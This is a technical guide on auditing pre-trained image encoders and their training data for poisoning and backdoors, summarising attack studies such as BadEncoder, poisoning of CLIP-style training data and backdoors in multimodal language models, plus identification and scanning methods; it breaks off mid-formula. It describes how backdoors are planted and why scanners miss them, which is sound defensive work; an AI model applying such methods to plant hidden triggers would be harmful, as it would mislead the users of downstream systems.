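# Auditing Pre-trained Image Encoders and Their Training Data for Poisoning and Backdoors

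## How a poisoned encoder affects the models built on it

An image encoder is a neural network that turns an image into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. A good encoder gives similar images similar embeddings, so the embeddings of truck photographs are close to one another and far from those of ship photographs. Other models can work from the embeddings instead of the pixels. Training such an encoder takes a lot of data and computing time. For example, OpenAI trained CLIP, released in 2021, on 400 million captioned images collected from the internet. Many developers therefore download an encoder someone else trained and build their own classifier or other system, called the downstream model, on top of it.

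If somebody has tampered with an encoder, or with the images it was trained on, the downstream models may inherit the effects even when their developers made no mistake. Auditors look for both poisoning and backdoors. Poisoning means placing chosen samples in training data to change what the trained model does. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger.

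### Training without labels

Self-supervised learning dispenses with human labels and takes its signal from the data. In its contrastive form, the network learns to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, use a method called SimCLR to illustrate the version that needs only images. From a batch of N images, the training program makes two altered copies of each by random cropping, blurring and similar operations. Two copies of the same image form a positive pair, and copies of different images form negative pairs. For a positive pair (i, j) the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

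$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here z is a vector computed from a copy's embedding, k runs over all the other copies in the batch, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The function sim is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The loss falls as the vectors for two copies of one image become more similar to each other and less similar to the vectors for copies of other images.

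CLIP applies the same idea to images and captions. It uses one encoder for images and another for text, and both map their inputs into a shared embedding space. A batch of N captioned images gives N positive pairs and N × (N − 1) negative pairs, each of which matches an image with another image's caption. After training, the embeddings of truck pictures are close to the embedding of "a photo of a truck". No human reviews the captions, so training uses whatever text came with an image as the correct caption.

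### Three uses, and one ship

The most common way to use an encoder is to freeze it, meaning its weights stay fixed, and train a small classifier on its embeddings of labelled images. CLIP-style encoders also allow zero-shot classification, which needs no labelled images. The developer writes a caption for each class, and the system assigns a new image to the class whose caption has the most similar embedding. An encoder can also process images for a multimodal language model, which answers questions about pictures. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) points out that two widely used models of this kind, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, keep a downloaded encoder frozen throughout their own training.

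Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) follow one example through the first two uses in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*. An attacker has backdoored an encoder so that images with the trigger get embeddings like those of trucks. Without the trigger, a photograph of a ship gets an embedding near other ships, and the classifier labels it correctly. With the trigger, the same photograph gets an embedding near the trucks, and the classifier labels it a truck. The classifier learned to label that region "truck" from clean images, so inspecting its training data would reveal nothing wrong. In zero-shot use, the triggered photograph's embedding is closer to that of "a photo of truck" than to that of "a photo of ship", so the ship is again labelled a truck.

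Feng and colleagues also measured how much a trigger changes embeddings, using 1,024 random images from CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs. In a clean encoder, stamping the trigger on all the images raised the average cosine similarity between their embeddings only from 0.22 to 0.29. In a backdoored encoder, it raised the average from 0.24 to 0.99, giving unrelated images nearly identical embeddings. Without the trigger, the backdoored encoder's embeddings were about as spread out as the clean encoder's.

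### What attackers aim at, and how they get in

Poisoning can cause targeted errors without creating a backdoor. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines targeted poisoning as an attack that changes a model's prediction on a small number of targeted samples. For example, the model may misclassify one particular photograph, even if nothing has been added to it. A backdoor is more flexible because the attacker can add the trigger to any image, long after training has finished, to make the model produce the output the attacker chose. An auditor can search for a backdoor's trigger, but this won't detect targeted poisoning, which doesn't use one.

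An attacker can compromise an encoder through its training data or its weights. The first route doesn't require access to the model, since the attacker can, for instance, publish images where a web crawler will collect them. The second involves altering a finished encoder before release. Jia and colleagues describe how this could be done by a dishonest provider, or by a third party who takes a clean encoder from an honest provider, modifies it and republishes it. In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) still count both routes as threats to the shared encoders that current vision systems are built on.

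Few attacks have been documented outside the laboratory. NIST lists attacks on Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Google's Gmail spam filter and the VirusTotal malware service. All three systems kept learning from what users sent them. None was a pre-trained image encoder, so the case for auditing encoders rests on experiments.

### The experiments of 2021

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, added poisoned samples to Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web images, and trained CLIP-style models on it. With 300 poisoned images, 0.01% of the set, a backdoor attack on zero-shot classifiers succeeded 50% of the time, using a trigger patch that covered less than 1% of the picture. Earlier backdoor attacks on models trained with labels needed to poison about 1% of the data on average when the attacker left the labels correct. Targeted poisoning with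 only three samples gave a 40% chance that the model would assign one chosen image to one chosen class out of a thousand. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy on ordinary images, so a standard benchmark would not have revealed the poisoning.

A backdoor attack may depend more on a minimum number of poisoned images than on a minimum percentage of the dataset. When Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned images at 300 and varied the dataset from 50,000 samples to 3 million, the backdoor's strength hardly changed. With 75 poisoned images, its strength held until the dataset reached about a million samples, then fell. Poisoning 0.01% of CLIP's 400 million pairs would take 40,000 images. If the number matters more than the percentage, far fewer might be enough, but the cost of training kept Carlini and Terzis from testing anything near that scale. Model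 size also mattered. Their attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters, worked only some of the time at 5 million, and worked consistently at 30 million.

Carlini and Terzis found that their backdoor could work on a zero-shot classifier and fail on a classifier trained on embeddings from the same encoder. They had no explanation and left the question to later research. Auditors who test one use of an encoder evidently cannot assume it will behave the same way in another.

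BadEncoder, an attack by Jia and colleagues, starts from a clean encoder and adjusts its weights so that triggered images get embeddings similar to that of an example image of the target class, while the embeddings of ordinary images stay roughly the same. The attacker doesn't need access to the downstream classifier's training data or training process. In the main test, the encoder was pre-trained on CIFAR10 and the classifier sorted images from STL10, which has ten classes.

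| Encoder and downstream use (target "truck", STL10) | Triggered images labelled "truck", clean encoder | Triggered images labelled "truck", backdoored encoder | Accuracy on ordinary images, clean → backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 encoder, trained classifier | 10.38% | 99.73% | 76.14% → 76.18% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, trained classifier | 10.00% | 99.81% | 97.09% → 96.69% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, zero-shot | 10.08% | 99.96% | 94.60% → 92.80% |

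The figures for the clean encoder are about what chance would produce with ten equally likely classes. The 1.8-point loss in the last row is the largest in the CLIP tests, and a customer without the original encoder for comparison would have little reason to notice it.

BadEncoder can also fail, because it ties the trigger to an example picture and works only if the downstream classifier recognises that picture as the target class. Jia and colleagues tried three photographs of trucks. The classifier misclassified two of them, and the attack's success rate with those two fell to 11.64% and 0.23%. Using all three photographs raised it to 99.24%. A downstream model can therefore appear clean even though its encoder is backdoored, and another classifier built on the same encoder may still be vulnerable.

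### What later work confirmed

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, repeated the training-data attack on the 2.3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions that they could still download. With a convolutional image encoder, ResNet-50, poisoning 0.01% of the data with a patch trigger gave a 100% success rate, higher than the original figure. On ViT-B/16, a transformer, the patch worked 99.8% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, but several other triggers at that rate reached only 12% to 41%. The 0.01% figure is therefore sound for a visible patch on a ResNet-50 but should not be used as a general rule. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ToxicTextCLIP*, planted triggers in the captions instead of the images and reported success rates of up to 98.68%.

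The evidence for multimodal language models is more mixed. When Liu and Zhang adapted BadEncoder to the CLIP encoder inside LLaVA, it succeeded about 2% of the time and damaged the model's answers about ordinary images. On MiniGPT-4, which uses a different encoder called EVA, it succeeded about 99% of the time. Poisoning the training data was even less effective at steering an encoder toward a chosen picture, raising the similarity between triggered images and the target image by at most 0.033. Liu and Zhang attribute this to captions, which tie the trigger to a general idea and leave out the visual detail. A language model uses a much longer and more detailed set of features than a classifier does. Their own attack, designed for multimodal language models, altered the encoder's weights and succeeded 98% to 100% of the time on both systems. The backdoored encoder also worked unchanged in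 a larger version of LLaVA. Multimodal language models can therefore inherit backdoors from their encoders, though an attack built for classifiers may not work on them.

### The questions for an audit

An auditor who is handed a finished system has three things to find out:

- Which encoder does the system use?
- Does that encoder carry a backdoor?
- Did the encoder's training data contain poison?

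How far the auditor gets depends on access.

| Access | What the auditor can obtain | Typical situation |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The system's labels, scores or text for submitted images | A commercial service |
| Embeddings | The encoder's vector for each submitted image | An encoder behind a programming interface |
| Weights | The whole network, including how its output responds to a small change in any pixel | A downloaded encoder |
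| Training data | The images and captions, or a list of their web addresses | A developer checking its own corpus |

Having one of these kinds of access does not guarantee having another. OpenAI published CLIP's weights but not its 400 million training pairs, so outsiders can inspect the encoder but cannot search the data it learned from. The reverse is true when the dataset is public and the model is private. Chen and colleagues observe that downstream users typically cannot see the pre-training data or the training procedure, so most people with a reason to ask the third question cannot answer it.

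An auditor also cannot infer one answer from another. Identifying an encoder as CLIP may establish its architecture and origin, but it doesn't show that the weights are unmodified, because the attacker Jia and colleagues describe republishes an altered copy of a genuine encoder. The history of the training data doesn't show this either. Jia and colleagues used CIFAR10 images to put a backdoor into CLIP, without access to its original training pairs, so a complete search of OpenAI's corpus would have found no trace of the backdoor.

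An auditor who finds poisoned images in a training set also cannot conclude that every encoder trained on it is dangerous. Huang and colleagues trained several encoders on the same patch-poisoned data. Ordinary training produced a backdoor that worked every time. Two training methods designed to resist poison, RoCLIP and SafeCLIP, cut the success rate to 0.1% and zero, respectively. Removing the most suspicious tenth of the data before ordinary training was similarly effective. However, targeted poisoning of a single image still succeeded every time against both RoCLIP and SafeCLIP, and only the filtering stopped it.

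A backdoor may arise without an attacker. Huang and colleagues noticed 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake in Conceptual Captions, all with the same caption and making up about 0.03% of the dataset. They suspected that models had learned the picture as a trigger, so they tested a public encoder from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, trained on data from a larger collection in the same series. A trigger pattern they recovered from the encoder made it match 98.92% of ordinary test images to the cake caption. They regard the backdoor as unintentional, so an auditor who finds a working trigger still has to establish whether someone planted it.

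## Identifying the encoder behind a downstream model

An auditor who knows which encoder a system uses can download a reference copy, look up known problems and choose suitable tests. The developer often knows which encoder it is, so the auditor starts with documents and files. If the developer can't or won't help, the auditor has to infer the encoder from the system's outputs, which is slower and less certain.

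### Model cards and stated base models

Many developers get their encoders from Hugging Face, a website that hosts millions of models. A model's page there may include a model card, in which the publisher describes the model, and a metadata field that names the base model it derives from. Both are often missing. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67% of models had a card. According to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), 29.6% of 1.92 million models named a base model and 7.1% named a training dataset. Some models named no base model because their developers trained them from scratch. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covered only the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads and still found many documentation fields weak or empty.

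If the metadata field is empty, the text of the card may still name the base model. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) describes a test of this on 2,055 cases with missing metadata but a known base model. A program listed the model names in each card in order of appearance. The list included the right base model 54.3% of the time, and when it did, that model was nearly always first.

Cards can also be wrong. The publisher writes the card, so somebody who republishes an altered copy of CLIP can reuse the genuine card. Even an accurate card may be too vague. OpenAI released several CLIP encoders, and OpenCLIP released others with the same architectures, so an auditor can't tell from "uses CLIP" which weights to download.

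### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash. If the system's encoder file has the same hash as the official release, nobody has altered the encoder since its release. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the hash changes not only when someone plants a backdoor but also when someone fine-tunes the encoder (trains it further for a new task) or saves it in another file format. Sometimes the developer has merged the encoder into a larger model, so there is no separate file to check.

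A hash comparison also depends on where the official hash came from. An attacker who can replace a file on a website may also be able to replace the hash printed beside it. Digital signatures address this by tying the hash to an identity. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes the procedure. The publisher computes a hash for each of the model's files, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The user checks the signature, recomputes the hashes from the downloaded files and confirms that every one matches the manifest.

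A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the encoder is safe. A publisher who planted a backdoor, or unknowingly trained on poisoned images, can sign the result like any other model. CoSAI also warns that an insider could tamper with a model between training and publication, and recommends signing as early as possible. Anyone who fine-tunes or converts the model has to sign it again. The new signature identifies the new publisher, and it covers the original encoder only if that publisher includes a claim about it.

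Signatures would help against the attacker Jia and colleagues describe, who alters an honest provider's encoder and republishes it. Without the provider's signing credentials, the attacker would have to leave the copy unsigned or sign it under another name, and users would still need to notice the missing or different signature.

Model signing is recent and its coverage is patchy. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reported that Hugging Face supported signed changes to a model's files but did not publish users' public keys, so outsiders had to rely on the website's "verified" mark. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, April 2025) announced a free tool that signs models of any size or format. NVIDIA now signs all the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue, and Google's Kaggle has tested a prototype that signs models automatically on upload,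 according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). The tool's October 2025 release, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), was still labelled "alpha". CLIP came out four years before version 1.0, so auditors of older encoders will probably have to rely on hashes.

### Comparing weights and embeddings

An auditor with the system's weights can compare them with those of a candidate encoder. If the encoder weights are identical, the system uses that encoder. This test will often work because many developers freeze the encoder. If the weights are close but not identical, one encoder probably derives from the other. The difference could come from fine-tuning, lower numerical precision or a backdoor attack such as BadEncoder.

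With a larger collection of models, an auditor can try to reconstruct their family tree. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) defines the task of determining from weights alone which model was fine-tuned from which. The original model is the root, every other model has one parent, and all the models in a tree share an architecture.

For multimodal language models, the comparison should focus on the image encoder. Huang, Tong and Chen (2026), in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that identification methods designed for text models can confuse two systems that share a language model but have different image encoders. Such sharing is common, and Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-Qwen2-7B, for example, both use Qwen2. Their method, AttnPrint, measures how strongly each layer connects words to parts of an image. They tested it on 154 models from 19 architectures,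 and it can recognise modified copies of a multimodal model. However, it compares whole systems and would not by itself identify the encoder.

If the auditor can get embeddings but not weights, they can send the same images to the system's encoder and a candidate, then compare the embeddings. Identical embeddings are strong evidence of the same encoder, though a backdoored copy could match closely on every image without the trigger. When the embeddings differ, the auditor can still compare which images each encoder treats as similar. *The Shared Substrate of Modern Encoders* (Radwan, 2026) used a measure of this kind, after subtracting the similarity expected by chance. The measure separated encoders of the same family from unrelated ones with an AUC of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Three attempts to reconstruct the full family tree all scored below 0.5, and Radwan concludes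 that the method identifies families, "not exact ancestry". It might therefore identify a backdoored CLIP as a CLIP without distinguishing it from a clean one.

Researchers have also developed lineage tests for language models that don't require weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes sending random prompts to a suspect model and a possible parent and counting how often their outputs agree. Unrelated control models provide a baseline for chance agreement, and the test reports a p-value. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) reconstructs whole family trees. It assumes that a child model keeps its parent's improved ability to predict the parent's fine-tuning data. These methods compare generated text or the probabilities of text, so they don't carry over directly to an image classifier that returns only a label.

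### Identifying an encoder with queries alone

*Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for this harder case. The auditor needs a list of N candidate encoders, a way to get embeddings from each, and ordinary query access to the system, which the paper calls the service. The system's encoder does not have to be on the list.

The test relies on the fact that two images can look completely different and still have almost the same embedding under one encoder. Under another encoder, their embeddings will usually be far apart. The auditor starts with an ordinary photograph x and a random image x′. For candidate encoder fᵢ, the auditor repeatedly adjusts x′ to reduce the squared distance between the two embeddings:

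$$\mathcal{L}_i(x') = \lVert f_i(x') - f_i(x) \rVert_2^2$$

An auditor with the candidate's weights can calculate which changes to the pixels will reduce the distance. Fu and colleagues assume the auditor has less access, so they estimate those changes by making small random changes to x′ and requesting the new embeddings. For each candidate, they made five synthetic images for each of 10 photographs, or 50 in total.

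The auditor then sends the photographs and synthetic images to the service. If the service uses fᵢ, it should often give a synthetic image the same label as the photograph it imitates. With g(x) as the service's label for image x, the candidate's score is the share of the 50 pairs whose labels agree:

$$\zeta_i = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \mathbf{1}\left[g(x'_{i,j,k}) = g(x_j)\right]$$

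The bracketed term counts 1 when the labels agree and 0 when they don't. A raw score can mislead, because a classifier may give most strange-looking images the same label. If some of the photographs also have that label, every candidate gets matches. The test therefore asks how far each score stands out from the others:

$$z_i = \frac{\zeta_i - \bar{\zeta}}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{m=1}^{N}(\zeta_m - \bar{\zeta})^2}$$

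Here ζ̄ is the mean of all N scores and s is their standard deviation. If exactly one candidate has a z above 1.7, the test identifies it as the service's encoder. Otherwise, it identifies none.

One of the services classified CIFAR-10 images using a version of ResNet-34 from timm, an open-source model library. That encoder scored 52%, another scored 2%, and the other four scored zero. The mean is 9 and the standard deviation is 21.1, so the top candidate has z = (52 − 9)/21.1 = 2.04, and the test correctly identifies it.

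Almost all the cost comes from making the synthetic images. Each of the 50 images goes through 100 rounds of adjustment, with 100 random changes per round and two queries per change, or a million queries per candidate encoder. At $0.0001 per image, a typical price for a commercial embedding service, that is about $100. An auditor who has downloaded the candidate pays only for computing time. The service being audited receives only 310 queries for six candidates, and the auditor can reuse the synthetic images on other services.

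### What the test identified

Fu and colleagues built 18 image classification services by combining six encoders with three datasets, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Food-101. The test identified the right encoder in 16 services and no encoder in the other two. Two of the six encoders were ResNet-34s and two were ResNet-50s, so the test could often distinguish encoders with the same architecture but different training. Another version of the paper used 24 services and reports that the test identified the right encoder in all of them.

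| Service | Score of the true encoder | Highest score of another candidate | z of the true encoder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 (timm) | 52% | 2% | 2.04 | Correct |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 (Microsoft) | 54% | 42% | 1.94 | Correct |
| Food-101, CLIP | 2% | 0% | 2.04 | Correct |
| SVHN, ResNet-50 (Microsoft) | 30% | 24% | 1.54 | None named |
| SVHN, MobileNetV3 | 6% | 24% | −1.94 | None named |

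In the last case, the true encoder had the lowest score on the list. The failures may be related to SVHN, which contains images of house numbers, while the photographs the test imitates show everyday scenes. The classifier's design made little difference. When Fu and colleagues varied it from one layer to four on two of the CIFAR-10 services, the test identified the right encoder every time.

They also tested LLaVA-1.5. It gives no labels to compare, so they asked it to rate from 0 to 1 how similar each synthetic image was to its photograph. Of seven candidates, the true encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14-336px, had the highest average rating, 0.73, with a z-score of 1.88. A closely related CLIP encoder for smaller images was rated only 0.61. When the true encoder was removed from the candidates, the highest z-score was 1.52, and the test correctly identified none of the others as the encoder.

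A service's image processing can interfere with the test. JPEG compression, which many websites apply to uploads, made the test fail on both services where it was tried. Enlarging the synthetic images from 64 × 64 to 512 × 512 pixels before sending them restored the correct result. The test also assumes that the service has only one encoder.

### When the true encoder is not on the list

Fu and colleagues write that their test "does not make false-positive inferences at all". This held for all 18 services when the true encoder was a candidate, and it still held when they retrained each classifier five times. When they removed the true encoder from the candidate list for the six CIFAR-10 services, the test named a wrong encoder for one of them. An auditor usually can't be sure that the list is complete, so one in six is the more relevant figure, although six cases are too few for a precise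 error rate.

The mistake occurred in the worked example. Without ResNet-34 (timm), the remaining scores are 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.894. The top candidate matched on only one pair out of 50, but its z-score is 1.79, so the test identifies it as the encoder.

The published scores allow the same check on the other 12 services. It names one more wrong encoder, bringing the total to two in 18. This happens on Food-101, where removing ResNet-50 (timm) leaves Microsoft's ResNet-50 with a score of 8% and z = 1.73. In seven other cases the remaining scores were all tied, and one more match for any candidate would have been enough for the check to name it.

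The formula for z explains why so little evidence can be enough. Suppose one score is d above the mean. The other N − 1 scores must together be d below it, and their squared distances from the mean add up to at least d²/(N − 1), the value when all of them are equal. The sum of squares for the whole list is then at least d² + d²/(N − 1) = d²N/(N − 1). Dividing by N − 1 and taking the square root gives s ≥ d√N/(N − 1), and therefore

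$$z \le \frac{N-1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

| Candidates on the list | Highest possible z |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.79 |
| 6 | 2.04 |
| 7 | 2.27 |
| 10 | 2.85 |

With four candidates or fewer, the test can never identify an encoder. With five or more, a candidate gets the maximum z whenever it leads and all the others tie, regardless of the size of its lead. This is why CLIP on Food-101 got a z of 2.04 from one match in 50, the same as ResNet-34 (timm) on CIFAR-10 with 26 matches. The CLIP answer was correct, but if a classifier gave labels at random from 101 classes, a wrong candidate would get at least one match in 50 about 39% of the time. Wrong candidates matched less often in the actual tests, where only two of their 30 scores on Food-101 were above zero. Auditors should still report the number of matches along with z.

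This matters most for an auditor checking whether a service uses any of several encoders known to be backdoored. If the auditor lists only those encoders and the service uses a clean one, the true encoder is missing from the list and a stray match could lead to a false accusation. With a list of four backdoored encoders, the test could never identify any of them. If the test finds no match, the service could still be using a backdoored encoder that nobody has reported.

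A better list would include the clean encoders the developer is likely to have used. The test can then fail, however, if a clean encoder and its backdoored copy respond to the synthetic images in the same way. For example, if two of six candidates have equal high scores and the rest have zero, each of the two gets a z of only 1.29 and the test identifies neither. The raw scores would still show that the service probably uses one of the two.

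### Fine-tuned and backdoored encoders

Fu and colleagues kept every encoder frozen, so their results don't show whether the test works after a developer has fine-tuned one. An earlier version of the idea, from Chen, Shen and colleagues' *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2021), gives some indication. They also made pairs of images with matching embeddings and compared a classifier's labels for each pair, but they used the candidate encoders' weights to make the images. With frozen encoders and 100 pairs per candidate, they identified the right encoder for all 126 classifiers they tested.

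Accuracy tended to fall as Chen, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned more of the encoder's layers. The results became noticeably less clear for ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121. These networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale values using averages from the training data. Fine-tuning updates those averages, and the researchers suggest that this shifts the embeddings enough to spoil the match.

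Their test also sometimes named an encoder when no candidate was correct. It did so for five of 18 classifiers built on an unlisted encoder and for five of 36 models trained from scratch, even though a candidate had to match on at least 30% of its pairs. Applying the same minimum to the scores of Fu and colleagues would remove both wrong answers, but also six of the 16 correct ones.

Chen, Shen and colleagues propose a further check to guard against classifiers that give most strange images the same label. The auditor discards the matches on the most common label and counts the rest. At least seven matches must remain to rule out random labelling at the 1% significance level. All the answers that passed this check were correct, but this result comes from classifiers whose encoder was on the list.

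In their experiment most relevant to an audit, they fine-tuned three clean encoders to add backdoors and put all six versions on the list. The test picked the right version for 19 of 27 classifiers built on the backdoored encoders and 15 of 27 built on the clean ones. An auditor who knew the architecture and guessed at random between the two versions would expect to get about 13 or 14 of each 27 right. Queries may therefore identify a family of encoders but leave serious doubt about whether the service uses the original or a tampered copy.

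### Watermarks

An encoder's owner can make identification easier by adding a watermark before release. The watermark is a hidden, recognisable response that the owner can later check for in a suspect model. Fu and colleagues point to two schemes for self-supervised encoders, SSLGuard (2022) and SSL-WM (2024). SSL-WM is designed for checking models through queries alone.

Both require the owner to add the watermark in advance, and an outside auditor needs the owner to run the check or share the secret behind it. Copies of an encoder released without a watermark can't gain one later. Huang, Tong and Chen add that watermarks can make a model less useful, and Chen, Shen and colleagues describe an arms race in which new attacks break existing schemes. A surviving watermark is evidence of where an encoder came from, but an attacker might add a backdoor without disturbing the watermark. Without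 a watermark, an owner can still look for signs that an encoder is a copy by using dataset inference, a statistical test of whether a model learned from a particular collection.

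## Scanning the downstream model for an inherited backdoor

An auditor can test a classifier for backdoors without knowing which encoder it uses. The two best-known scanners date from 2019, before researchers had published attacks on self-supervised encoders. They need the classifier's weights and some clean images, but not the trigger or the target (the class the attacker wants assigned to images containing the trigger).

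### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) uses trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to find the smallest pattern that produces backdoor-like behaviour. Pictures of ships, dogs and chairs normally need large changes before a classifier will label them all as "truck", but a small patch is enough if the classifier has a backdoor with "truck" as its target.

The program tests every class in turn. It adjusts a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Pixel p of image x becomes

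$$x'_p = (1 - m_p)\,x_p + m_p\,\Delta_p$$

For class t, the program looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m \rVert_1$$

The first term is small when the classifier f assigns label t to the altered images. The second term is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels replaced. The program varies the weight λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images still get label t.

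This gives one trigger size, s, for each class. The anomaly index measures how far a class's trigger size is from the median size, M:

$$A_t = \frac{|s_t - M|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median distance of the sizes from M, and the constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation. The program flags a class as a likely target if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median. In a sample run on a backdoored traffic-sign classifier, the median size was 64.47 and the denominator was 13.24. One class had a trigger size of 16.12, so its index was (64.47 − 16.12)/13.24 = 3.65.

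In tests by Wang and colleagues, all six backdoored classifiers had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts all had one below 2. However, the index depends on the number of classes. With only two, such as "tumour" and "no tumour", both sizes are equally far from the median, so the index is always 1/1.4826, or 0.67, and Neural Cleanse can never flag either class. With many classes, false alarms become more likely. In a face classifier covering 1,283 people, Neural Cleanse flagged the true target and 23 other people.

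### ABS

Neural Cleanse can also recover the wrong pattern. *ABS* (Liu, Lee et al., 2019) ran it repeatedly on a classifier with a yellow rectangle as the trigger and "airplane" as the target. Neural Cleanse recovered a pattern close to the rectangle 60% of the time and one resembling a wing the other 40%. In another test, Neural Cleanse found every trigger covering up to 4% of the image but none covering more than 6%.

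ABS, short for Artificial Brain Stimulation, uses the classifier's internal neurons to guide the search:

1. The program runs a clean image through the classifier and records how strongly each neuron in a layer responds.
2. It varies one neuron's response, holds the rest of the layer fixed and watches the class scores. A neuron is suspicious if it raises one class far above the others, whatever the image shows.
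3. For each of the ten most suspicious neurons, it searches for a small trigger that activates that neuron and disturbs the others as little as possible.
4. It adds each trigger to clean images that it didn't use in the search and counts how many get the target label.

The share in the last step is the ABS score, REASR (the attack success rate of the reverse-engineered trigger). Feng and colleagues treat a classifier as backdoored if its REASR is above 0.88.

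Liu and colleagues tested 177 backdoored and 144 clean models. Most backdoored models scored 1.00, and no clean model scored above 0.80. The highest clean scores came from natural features, such as a pattern resembling antlers that made one classifier label most images "deer". The 0.88 threshold would have misclassified only one model, a backdoored traffic-sign detector that scored 0.77. Liu and colleagues instead compared a suspicious neuron's score with those of 100 randomly chosen neurons.

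ABS assumes that activating a single neuron is enough to produce the target label, so a backdoor spread across several neurons could escape it. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) concluded that both scanners had weaknesses their designers had not explored.

### One encoder, three classifiers

Feng and colleagues tested whether these scanners can detect a backdoor inherited from the encoder. They backdoored an encoder trained on CIFAR10, using a picture of the digit one from the SVHN house-number dataset as the target. They then trained three classifiers on the encoder and scanned each one.

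| Classifier's task | Accuracy on clean images | Neural Cleanse index (threshold 2) | ABS score (threshold 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, house numbers | 69% | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| STL-10, animals and vehicles | 76% | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 82% | 1.49 | 0.36 |

Both scanners found the backdoor in the house-number classifier, where the trigger worked every time, but neither found it in the other two, which have no class for the digit one. All three classifiers used the same encoder, so a clean scan of the traffic-sign classifier would not have protected a developer using that encoder to read house numbers.

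The auditor could train more classifiers on the encoder and scan those too. The main obstacle is guessing which tasks and classes an attacker might have chosen, not the time required, since each of these classifiers took 15 to 60 minutes to train and 3 to 16 minutes to scan.

A scan can also miss the backdoor when the target is among the classes. Jia and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on three classifiers built on encoders they had backdoored with BadEncoder. The trigger worked more than 98% of the time on each, but the indices were 1.94 for traffic signs, 1.34 for house numbers and 1.25 for STL10. Feng and colleagues got an index of 2.18 in a closely similar house-number test, also with a CIFAR10 encoder and the digit one as the target. An index slightly above or below 2 is therefore weak evidence either way.

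Jia and colleagues also tried MNTD, which trains a separate classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones. They trained it on 200 models of each kind, then tested it on 20 downstream classifiers, half of them built on a backdoored encoder. Its average accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. They suspect it failed because BadEncoder doesn't interfere with the training of the downstream classifier.

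Finding one backdoor doesn't rule out others. Jia and colleagues put three into a single encoder, each with its own trigger and a target in a different task. The attack success rates were 93% to 100%. An auditor who scanned only the traffic-sign classifier could find at best one of the three.

### Zero-shot systems

A zero-shot system matches images directly to captions and has no trained classifier. Feng and colleagues therefore conclude that Neural Cleanse and ABS, which scan classifiers, do not apply.

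This is clearly true of an encoder published on its own, without a list of captions. But once a developer chooses a list, the similarity between an image and each caption can serve as a class score, and a scanner can search for a trigger for each caption. The scanner would still miss a target that isn't on the list.

### A backdoor in the prompts

*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) uses similarity scores in this way to look for backdoors that may lie outside the encoder. The paper studies prompt tuning, a way to adapt CLIP without changing its image or text encoder. The developer trains a small network to generate part of the prompt anew for each image, instead of writing "a photo of a" before each class name. Some companies hire an outside provider to do this tuning.

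A dishonest provider can train the small network to respond to a trigger. The trigger barely changes the image's embedding, but it changes the prompts enough to make the target class the best match. BadCLIP, one such attack, succeeded 99% of the time on average with a trigger too faint to see.

CLIP-Inspector needs the model's weights, a list of possible target classes and about 1,000 unlabelled images unrelated to those classes. For each class c, it searches for one faint change δ to add to every image. With l as the similarity score for a class, it minimises

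$$L_c(\delta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\Big[l_c(x+\delta) - \max_{k \neq c} l_k(x+\delta)\Big], \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \frac{4}{255}$$

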